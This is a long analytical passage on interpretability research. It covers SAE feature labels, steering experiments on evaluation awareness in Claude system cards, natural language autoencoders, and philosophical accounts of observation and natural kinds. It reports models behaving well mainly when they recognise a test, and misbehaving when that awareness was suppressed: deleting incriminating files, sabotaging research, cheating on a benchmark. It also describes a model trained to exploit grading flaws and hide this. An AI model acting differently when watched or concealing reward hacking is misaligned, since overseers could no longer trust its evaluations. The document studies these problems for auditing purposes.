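A model that behaves well only when it recognises a safety test will look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, describes an attempt to measure this using the model's internal features. Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one on simulated scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour. Four features that were more active in the final version were labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". A language model labelled most features in the dictionary, but people rewrote these four labels.

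None of the four labels refers to being tested. Anthropic inferred evaluation awareness from the labels and the situations in which the features fired. This inference depends on the kind claim, because a model could represent a text as artificial without representing itself as being tested.

To find out whether these features affect behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from each of them. It also steered away from six other features, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream", and from four directions that didn't come from an SAE. One of these directions was the model's activation on a sentence about an AI undergoing testing minus its activation on a sentence about an AI having an ordinary conversation. The table gives the rates of misaligned actions before steering and the highest rate after steering away from any single direction.

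| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, before | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Two comparisons make this evidence stronger than the labels. Steering with ten random features at the same strength caused no misaligned actions in the simulated temptations, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in any arbitrary direction. The directions made from pairs of sentences needed no labels, and steering away from them could also cause misbehaviour. In one scenario, the unsteered model didn't mention a test and refused to delete incriminating files, but it deleted them when researchers suppressed the testing direction.

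Anthropic considers another explanation, that the directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so steering weakens both. It thinks this is less likely, partly because the features' examples don't seem to concern ethics. That argument assumes the labels and examples are complete. The feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" promotes the word "fraud", so suppressing it might make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing rather than tests. One transcript counts against this, because with the feature suppressed, the model wrote that it was violating a data policy and then did so anyway.

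The features explain less of the model's behaviour when nobody is steering it. Anthropic took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The features' activations predicted which of these were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly. So evaluation awareness probably contributes to good behaviour in some tests, but most of the variation between responses has other causes.

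Anthropic also reports that none of the features that changed most during training were related to deception or secrecy, but warns that this is far from conclusive. Treating this finding as evidence against deception is much like the auditor's inference from an inactive "deception" feature, and it has the same weaknesses.

Later system cards use internal evidence more routinely. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had modest effects on its behaviour so far. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses that the model is "aware" that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. This is a stronger claim than saying that an internal signal tracks transgression, because such a signal could just represent what the text is about.

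The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from automated audits, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts if it scores at least 6, which requires a link between the internal evidence and a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which cites these figures, objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a judge can find a link plausible without measuring what the model would otherwise have done.

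A simple behavioural test can measure that difference without labels. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial environment. It shows that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can change what it does, but it doesn't show how often the model suspects a test when nobody mentions one.

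### "Deception" features and claims of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used labelled features to investigate whether language models are role-playing when they claim to have experiences. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to keep focusing on its own focus, and then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. During this exchange they steered it with SAE features available through Goodfire, which had labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona".

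In each trial, Berg and colleagues turned two to four of these features up or down together. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down, and in 16% of 50 with them turned up. They argue that if the claims were role-play, turning up the role-play features should have produced more of them. Because it produced fewer, they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They say they are not concluding that current models are conscious.

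The difference is large, so steering with these features almost certainly changes the answers. But the argument depends on the claim that the features make the model deceive or play a part. Turning them up might just make the model write about deception.

Some of the answers that Berg and colleagues published fit this alternative. With the features turned up, the model called its own words "a fabrication of awareness" in one denial, and in another it described a machine built "to maintain the illusion of awareness". If steering makes the model write about pretence, it will probably describe its own awareness as a pretence, and the denial is then not evidence of whether the model is being honest.

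Berg and colleagues' best evidence for the labels comes from applying the same steering to a different task, TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that common misconceptions can lead people to answer wrongly. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. Scores were also higher with the features turned down in 28 of 29 categories. They take this as a sign that the features affect honesty in general.

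This makes it less likely that the features matter only for questions about consciousness. But TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, not whether the model is lying. Steering towards misdirection or fictional characters could make answers less accurate without changing how honestly the model reports what it represents as true. Better evidence would come from giving the model a reason to lie about questions it can demonstrably answer correctly. If the labels are right, the features should activate when it lies, and turning them down should make it tell the truth.

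Berg and colleagues also checked whether the steering undoes safety training, which teaches many models to deny being conscious. The steering had little systematic effect on violent, sexual or political content, which safety training also discourages. This is good evidence that the steering doesn't weaken safety training in general, though they acknowledge that it could still weaken the training to deny consciousness in particular.

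Another control creates a problem for Berg and colleagues' argument. They repeated the steering after prompts about Roman history, after prompts about consciousness as an idea, and with no preparation. The model never claimed to have experiences, whichever way they turned the features. They conclude that the effect is specific to self-reference. But if these features cause the model to role-play its denials, turning them down should have weakened the denials here too. One could reply that these denials were honest because the model had no experience to report. In that case, the standard disclaimers that models give in these conditions aren't role-play, although Berg and colleagues cite them in support of their suggestion.

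They themselves also raise the possibility that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as role-play. The features could then fail to detect the imitation even if their labels were accurate, so the experiment would not show that the claims of experience are true.

### Describing a whole activation in text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without a dictionary of features and describes an entire activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h, and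 the score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstruction that always outputs h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The NLAs in this work reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Text can get a high score on this measure without being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. The resulting descriptions are fluent but often contain false details. For example, one description of a passage on Korean history mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

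Because of these errors, the researchers treat the descriptions as hypotheses and test them in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the prompt gave any plausible cue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, so they searched the training data and found such examples. This strongly supports their hypothesis, because the search could have found none.

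In another case, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted in the prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. As predicted, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

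The researchers also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with an NLA could identify the cause of its behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. Because the cause was planted, this test has a known correct answer, unlike audits of ordinary models.

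However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model being studied, so its descriptions might have come from what that model learned in training rather than from the activation. This is probably not the whole explanation, because NLAs for a later layer didn't mention the grading flaws themselves, though they often mentioned particular habits that the flaws had caused.

To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its answers. The percentage rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic.

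### Whether rebuilding an activation explains it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) objected that a text can contain enough information to rebuild an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from those words alone, so the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the reconstruction score.

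Descriptions can also be wrong about a text's topic and still score perfectly. Suppose the activation for a baking recipe is (1, 0) and the activation for a text about dogs is (0, 1). The verbalizer describes the recipe as "about dogs" and the dog text as "a recipe". If the reconstructor has learned to turn "about dogs" into (1, 0) and "a recipe" into (0, 1), it rebuilds both vectors exactly. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then 1 − 0/0.5 = 1, even though both descriptions are false.

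*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers started training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) with deliberately bad guesses about the text. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet it rebuilt activations almost as well as NLAs that had started with sensible guesses. In those NLAs, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6%. The researchers judged plausibility rather than accuracy because nobody knows the true description of an activation.

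Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the information isn't hidden in the exact wording. But a French translation of "about dogs" still means "about dogs", so this test would not detect a code like the one in the example. The experiment with bad guesses shows that good reconstruction is not a sufficient reason to believe Anthropic's descriptions. It doesn't show that they are mostly false, since training started from sensible summaries and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

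Anthropic had already conceded part of this. Its public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, says that Anthropic can't directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. There is also some evidence that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, reconstruction suffered more if the claim was true. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. They add that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the text rather than truth.

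Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their case studies by other methods, but worry that these checks are weakest for hidden goals and evaluation awareness, where the tool would be most useful. Steering and realistic prompts may show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but that state could represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested.

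The steering result makes an explanation based only on format less likely, since the steering direction came from a prompt about testing and its matched control. But it doesn't show whether the model believed it was being tested or only represented the topic of testing. Among 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, the NLA measure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions correctly identified the subject as testing, but this was not evidence that the model represented itself as being tested.

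Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains its role, and marking the explanation as a hypothesis until it passes a test. A researcher could edit an explanatory clause and run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the clause. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts. This is practical for a claim such as "even numbers earn a reward", which predicts a definite change in the answers, but harder for "the model believes it is being tested", because steering towards the topic of testing might change the model's behaviour in the same way as steering towards the belief.

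## How the observer's own concepts shape a label

An observation is theory-laden if its content depends on what the observer already believes or has words for. Philosophers developed the idea to describe scientific observation, but it applies just as well to a labeller reading snippets of text. A labeller can only describe a feature with concepts it already has, and if the labeller is a language model, those concepts come mostly from text that people wrote.

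### Three claims about observation

The idea that observation depends on theory is chiefly associated with Norwood Russell Hanson, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who wrote around 1960. According to Wikipedia's *Theory-ladenness*, the physicist Pierre Duhem probably had it some 50 years earlier. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Duhem described a visitor to a laboratory who sees an iron bar swing and a spot of light move along a ruler. The physicist there says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. Only someone who accepts a good deal of electrical theory can get from the first description to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives an everyday example. A thermometer reading is evidence of a patient's temperature only if certain assumptions about thermometers are true, whether or not the doctor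 has ever thought about them.

Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) extended this from instruments to eyesight. Hanson imagined Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn. Brahe, who believed that the Sun circles the Earth, sees the Sun rise, while Kepler sees the Earth turn towards it. In Hanson's view, they see the same object *as* different things, and neither first sees a neutral disc and then interprets it.

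Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) contains three claims that are worth keeping apart:

- **Theory guides what people look at.** An Aristotelian physicist who thinks of a pendulum as a stone struggling to fall would measure its weight, its height and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo, who thought of it as moving in a circle, measured the radius, the angle and the time per swing.
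- **Theory shapes what people see.** Psychologists briefly showed people playing cards that included impossible ones, such as a black four of hearts. People reported a normal card, and it took repeated showings before they described the odd one correctly.
- **Theory shapes the words people use to report it.** Two physicists with different theories of heat may both write "temperature" and mean different things.

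The second and third claims are easy to confuse. Someone looking at a feverish patient might report red spots, measles symptoms or a case of measles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can object that the observer may see the same thing each time, and that the reports differ in what the observer has learned to say.

### Where each claim applies to labelling

The people who set up a labelling procedure decide what the labeller sees by choosing the corpus, the length of the snippets and how strongly the feature has to fire. For example, BERT's neuron 221 seemed to respond to song meanings, dated events or things taken out of pockets, depending on the corpus. Most procedures also show the labeller the text that activates a feature but leave out the feature's effect on the model's output. This assumes that features are detectors. A labeller shown only the inputs can't discover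 that a feature is better described by the output it promotes.

Finding the pattern in a feature's examples is like seeing, in that an observer may dismiss whatever doesn't fit. In the 1870s, the physicist Arthur Worthington studied the splashes of falling drops by watching them under a flash and drawing what he saw. His drawings were symmetrical, but when he switched to photography in 1894, the photographs showed that the splashes were irregular. He then found that he had drawn some irregular splashes years earlier and dismissed them as accidents. Delphi's labelling prompt makes this mistake easy, because it lets the labeller leave out examples that seem uninformative.

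The labeller then has to choose a phrase. Suppose a feature fires on ten snippets about people lying. The label could be "words such as 'lie' and 'deceive'", "text about deception" or "deception", and the snippets may fit all three equally well. Choosing the last instead of the first is like reporting measles instead of red spots. An auditor who wants to know whether the model is deceiving someone needs the last label, but it goes furthest beyond the snippets.

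When a language model labels a feature badly, it is hard to tell whether it missed the pattern or failed to put it into words, because its words are usually the only evidence of what it found. The intruder test from Paulo and Belrose helps because a judge can pick out the odd text without describing what the others share.

### Why theory-laden observations can still be good evidence

A label can reflect more than the labeller's own concepts. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, he assumed that all electrons have the same charge. But the philosopher James Woodward argues that Millikan's results could have shown that there was no single stable value. An assumption built into an experiment is harmless to the extent that the results could show it to be false.

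Label scoring partly passes this test, because the score can come out at chance even though the labeller assumes that its examples have something in common. Scoring does not test the further assumption that the model groups texts for the reason given in the label.

Observers can also be checked without their knowledge. In the 1920s, two laboratories disagreed about whether silicon and some other elements gave off particles under bombardment. Hans Pettersson's assistants, who watched a screen for faint flashes, reported seeing them, but Ernest Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and secretly switched the equipment between its normal state and one in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both states. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a similar check by mixing random sets of sentences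 in with the real ones, and their annotators did much better than Pettersson's assistants. A machine labeller could be checked the same way, by giving it snippets with tokens marked at random and counting how often it returns a confident label.

James Bogen and James Woodward instead separate data from phenomena. Individual thermometer readings are data, and they depend on the instrument, the sample and other conditions in the room. When Bernard Katz recorded nerve impulses, his equipment also picked up his teacher's footsteps on the stairs. The melting point of lead, about 327.5 °C, is a phenomenon. Scientists infer it from many thermometer readings, and we can reasonably expect a theory to explain it.

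On this view, one label from one run is a piece of data, and the phenomenon is a pattern of firing that persists when the corpus, the draw of examples and the labeller change. Different wordings don't by themselves show that there is no such pattern. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini label the same features several times from different random examples. One common prompt for prose labels gave identical wording 12.2% of the time, and another never did, but many of these labels presumably meant much the same thing. Van der Ben and colleagues found something more worrying, which is that the score of a single feature can swing widely between draws. When that happens, much of the measurement reflects the choice of examples rather than the feature.

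The philosopher Ian Hacking defended microscopes on the grounds that different kinds show the same structures. Small dense bodies in blood platelets appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments rely on unrelated physical processes, so it would be an absurd coincidence if both produced the same false dots in the same places. The argument requires only that the instruments be unlikely to go wrong in the same way, even if each depends on theory. Kosso (1998) argues similarly in *Observation* that an observation can depend on some theory and still be a fair test, provided that it doesn't depend on the theory being tested.

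### How independent labellers and scorers are

A detection test checks a theory, the label, against recorded activations that the labeller's beliefs cannot change. The test can therefore expose a wrong label even if the same language model writes and scores it, as long as the test texts include the cases where the label fails.

Boggust and colleagues describe a feature labelled "musician" that fires on the names of famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. A person would reasonably expect it to fire on "guitarist" too, but it doesn't fire strongly on that word. If the scorer takes "musician" to mean musicians' names, as the labeller did, the label will score well and still mislead people. This is a risk when the same model writes and scores the labels, as in this study. The best remedy is to test labels on people, as *SAEExplainer* did.

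Independence matters much more when a second model's opinion takes the place of the activations. This happens when researchers count agreement with an existing label as success, or when someone using DECODE trusts a label because its three labellers agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim:

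both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each judge accepts wrong labels, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of wrong labels. If their errors are independent, both judges accept 4% of wrong labels. If the correlation is 0.3, both accept 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8%.

Language models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers adjusted for company. Using better models may therefore make labels more accurate but also make agreement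 between labellers a weaker check on the errors that remain.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what agreement is worth in a larger panel. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

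n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. If the same correlation held for labellers, the agreement of three would be worth 1.7 votes.

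It is uncertain whether these findings apply to labelling, because nobody in the studies was describing features. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Even a defensible reading is a problem in a label if language models share it and people don't, because people have to read the labels. Human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, though this comparison is rough because Kohli simulated them by drawing ten answers at random from each item's pool.

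Choosing a labeller and a judge from different companies helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs all paired models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of classifiers trained on different models' activations. With one type of classifier, pairing across model families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly. The formula explains why a more accurate judge usually helps more than a more different one. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces shared errors from 8.8% to 7.2%, while halving each judge's error rate reduces them to 3.7%.

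Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both judges a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both judges accept both claims, they have made the same error. But the check misses misconceptions that the judges share and apply consistently, because the judges never contradict themselves, and theory-ladenness would lead us to expect misconceptions of this kind. For example, two models that both take "musician" to mean a musician's name would pass the check.

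Labellers usually share examples as well as training. If the strongest examples leave out most of what a feature fires on, three excellent labellers will agree on the same misleading label. Hacking's argument is a reason to change the instrument instead of adding observers. A label written from activating text and a label written from the tokens a feature promotes draw on different measurements, so agreement between them is stronger evidence that the label is accurate. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a feature may well respond to one thing and promote another.

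### Wishful mnemonics

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. In a passage quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he argues that such a programmer is begging the question "until proven innocent", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. He recommends calling the main loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

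SAE features start out with identifiers such as G0034, and people add descriptions such as "starts with S", the label for feature 6510 of Gemma 2 2B. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a *vehicle*, which is the thing inside the model, such as a direction, and its *content*, which is what it represents. The number identifies the vehicle, but readers can easily mistake a label such as "deception" for a statement of its content.

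The comparison is a little unfair to labellers, who look at evidence before choosing a name, whereas McDermott's programmer named the loop after what he wanted it to do. But his remedy of replacing the label with a number and seeing what is left works well on arguments that use labels. Wang and colleagues' finding that one direction controls misalignment in GPT-4o still holds after the replacement, but little remains of Berg and colleagues' suggestion that Llama is role-playing when it denies being conscious.

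Mitchell extends the warning to benchmarks that researchers name after the skill they hope to measure. A test called "reading comprehension" led to headlines about computers reading better than people, although models could do well on it by using statistical shortcuts. Calling accuracy on a balanced detection test an "interpretability score" has the same problem, because SAEs trained on random networks can also do well on such tests.

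Features need labels because nobody could work with 16,384 bare numbers, but the labels can stay close to what someone has checked. For example, "fires on words for lying" is a less exciting label than "deception" but much harder to misuse.

### Vague labels and formal languages

A label can also be too vague to be wrong. Huang and colleagues criticise, for example, the neuron label "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food, pizza toppings, or both. Another label, "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", could mean words that begin with those two letters or negative prefixes in general, including "un" and "non".

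The word "specifically" causes a similar problem in the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could mean only periods or all sentence-ending marks. Suppose a neuron with this label fires on every period and nothing else, and 60 of the 100 sentence-ending marks in a test are periods. The label's precision is 100% if it means periods and 60% if it means all the marks. The scorer has to choose one meaning before scoring the label, and does so without stating the choice.

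Huang and colleagues regard vagueness as useful in ordinary conversation. It lets people say a lot in few words, because they can use context to settle what they mean and ask when they are unsure. But a reader usually can't question the model that wrote a label months ago. One could restrict labels to a more careful kind of English, but readers would then need training to understand them. Huang and colleagues conclude that an existing formalism with exact rules, such as a programming language, may be better.

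Boggust and colleagues have since tried something close to this. Their semantic regexes are modelled on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. The main components are these:

| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | The forms of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Words in a category | "red" and "blue", for the field "color" |
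| Context | A pattern, but only within a subject | "Green" in "Green Party", not in "green apple" |

Components can follow one another or form alternatives. For example, a feature for afternoon times is written as the field "time" followed by the symbol "p.m.". This avoids the problem with "specifically", because everything in the pattern is part of the prediction.

Boggust and colleagues report that structured labels were as accurate as prose labels for features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored both kinds. The paper's statistical test supports the claim for all three dictionaries on one measure, which checks whether texts written from the label activate the feature, but for only one dictionary on detection. The structured labels had a median length of 41 characters, against 139 for prose labels written with a Delphi-style prompt. When the examples changed, the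 labeller gave an identical structured label 33.6% of the time.

They also ran a study with 24 AI experts from their own institution. Each expert read a label, then wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. For 9 of 12 features, the gap in activation between the two kinds of phrase was at least as large with structured labels as with prose ones. One prose label mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format", and a participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", which the feature depends on. Prose did better for a feature that fires on days of the week in full sentences, because the structured label led many people to write just "Monday", which barely activated it. The study was small, and the researchers chose features that already had accurate labels of both kinds, so it is better evidence that people can read the notation than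 that the notation would improve bad labels.

The participants needed very little instruction, which answers part of Huang and colleagues' worry about training. But the proposal only partly solves the problem. A program can check a text for the symbol "p.m.", but only a person or a language model can decide whether a phrase belongs to the field "musician", which is itself one of these structured labels. A formal label for the auditor's feature would contain the field "deception", which is as vague as the English word. Boggust and colleagues found that fields become more common in later layers, so the notation is least exact for the abstract features people most want to understand.

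The notation also has assumptions about features built into it. Boggust and colleagues developed it by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding a component when they repeatedly found a pattern it couldn't express. All the components describe text that activates a feature, so the notation is poorly suited to features best described by their effect on the output. A formal language can also only combine the words it has, so it doesn't help when no word fits what the feature tracks.

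The structured labels are probably an improvement for simple features. For abstract ones, it would be more useful to store a few near misses with each label, such as a text about a lie that doesn't activate a feature labeled "deception". Readers could then see part of the feature's boundary that neither an English label nor a formula conveys.

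## Whether features are natural kinds

An auditor who finds a feature labelled "deception" hopes that it marks a real grouping inside the model, so that findings about some deceptive texts will hold for others. Philosophers call such groupings natural kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), they reflect the structure of the world rather than human interests. Zinc is a natural kind, but culinary vegetables are not, because people group them by their use in cooking.

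For a feature, the relevant part of the world is the language model. A feature could group texts that the model itself processes similarly, or its grouping could depend more on how someone trained the SAE. That people build language models doesn't rule out natural kinds in them. Vitamin C made in a factory is still vitamin C, for example, although philosophers disagree about kinds that exist only because people make them.

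### Why examples can't choose between two labels

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to challenge the idea that examples confirm a generalisation. A University of Notre Dame teaching page, *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it before now. Every emerald observed so far is therefore both green and grue. But if all emeralds are green, the next one we observe will be green, while if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. The observed emeralds fit both claims equally well, so fit alone can't explain why only the first inference is good. Goodman used the word "projectible" for predicates, such as "green", that we can reasonably extend to new cases.

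Suppose a feature fires on a plural noun in each of twenty examples, none of which comes from a recipe. The labels "plural nouns" and "plural nouns except in recipes" both fit all twenty, but they predict different behavior on plural nouns in recipes.

If the examples are a random sample, the absence of recipes is very slight evidence for the odd label. Suppose 1% of plural nouns occur in recipes. Twenty examples from a feature that fires on all plural nouns would then include no recipes 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Examples from a feature that fires on all plural nouns except those in recipes would never include one, so the sample favours the exception by a factor of only 1.2. Reducing the 82% to below 5% would take about 300 examples, and labellers usually get a few dozen.

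New cases can decide between these two labels. Someone can write ten recipes and check whether the feature fires on "onions" and "eggs", which is much easier than finding new emeralds. But if it does fire, "plural nouns except in knitting patterns" still fits every case tested, and nobody can test every possible exception of this kind.

Simplicity favors "plural nouns" because it is the shorter label, but which label is shorter depends on the language. If English had a word "plouns" for plural nouns outside recipes, "plouns" would be the shorter label, and "plural nouns" would become "plouns, and also plural nouns in recipes". Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" because "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to make predictions. That may justify a preference about emeralds, but the history of English words is weak evidence about the boundaries of an SAE's features.

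Absorption produces grue-like features, such as feature 6510, which fires on words that start with S but not on "short". Nobody would have guessed this exception from a preference for simple concepts or from the history of English.

The mechanism behind absorption is a better guide, because it predicts where exceptions are likely. A general feature may miss cases that are common enough to have their own feature. If the same dictionary has a feature for plural ingredients, "plural nouns except in recipes" is a serious possibility worth testing. An exception for knitting patterns is less likely if no feature covers them. A labeller who knows how SAEs go wrong can therefore run a few well-chosen tests instead of an endless list.

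### What different accounts of kinds require

W. V. Quine took up Goodman's problem in "Natural Kinds" (1969). He answered that two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one that are both grue. He thought people are born with a sense of similarity that evolution has roughly fitted to the world, and that science then corrects it. For example, things of the same colour look alike, but scientists find no deep similarity between them. Zoologists no longer need a general sense of how alike two animals are, because they can ask how recently the animals shared an ancestor.

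Richard Boyd thinks of kinds as clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Members of a species, for example, resemble one another because they interbreed and live under similar pressures. An odd individual can appear, but its oddity usually doesn't spread. No single property has to be present in every member of a kind, and the borders can be vague. Matthew Slater doesn't require a mechanism, as long as the cluster is stable enough to support predictions. Brian Ellis is much stricter. He holds that kinds have sharp borders and can overlap only if one contains the other.

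John Dupré defends promiscuous realism, the view that there are "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways of classifying objects in the world" (quoted in *Promiscuous Realism*, a critique of the view). These classifications may cut across one another. Gardeners count calla lilies as lilies and botanists don't, but for Dupré both classifications can be real.

Conventionalists deny that the botanist's classification is more natural than the gardener's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak version of this view, that science is unlikely to find natural divisions, from a strong version, that no such divisions exist.

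These accounts set very different standards for a "plural nouns" feature:

| Account | What the feature would need | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis | A sharp border, and no partial overlap with other kinds | Activations that fade gradually into other cases |
| Quine | Plural nouns that the model treats alike | Findings about some plural nouns that fail for others |
| Boyd | Several traits that occur together, and a cause that keeps them together | Traits that come apart on new text |
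| Dupré | Support for predictions, even if other dictionaries divide the same tokens differently | Predictions that fail |
| Conventionalism | Usefulness for someone's purpose | A purpose that it serves badly |

Boyd's account fits language models well, because training can shape them as natural selection shapes species. A model that predicted "is" after "the geese" would make errors, and training would correct it. The same pressure makes the model predict "geese" more strongly after "these" than after "this". So we have reason to expect the model to treat plural nouns alike, including rare ones, and effects like these to occur together.

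But this pressure acts on the language model, not on the SAE. The model could have a well-behaved way of handling plurals that the SAE divides up badly. To support the kind claim on Boyd's account, researchers would have to show that the feature has the whole cluster of effects, including on nouns outside the original examples.

The philosopher Carl Craver doubts that nature alone determines where one mechanism ends and another begins. Someone studying a language model must also decide where to draw this boundary when choosing which layers to include in a mechanism.

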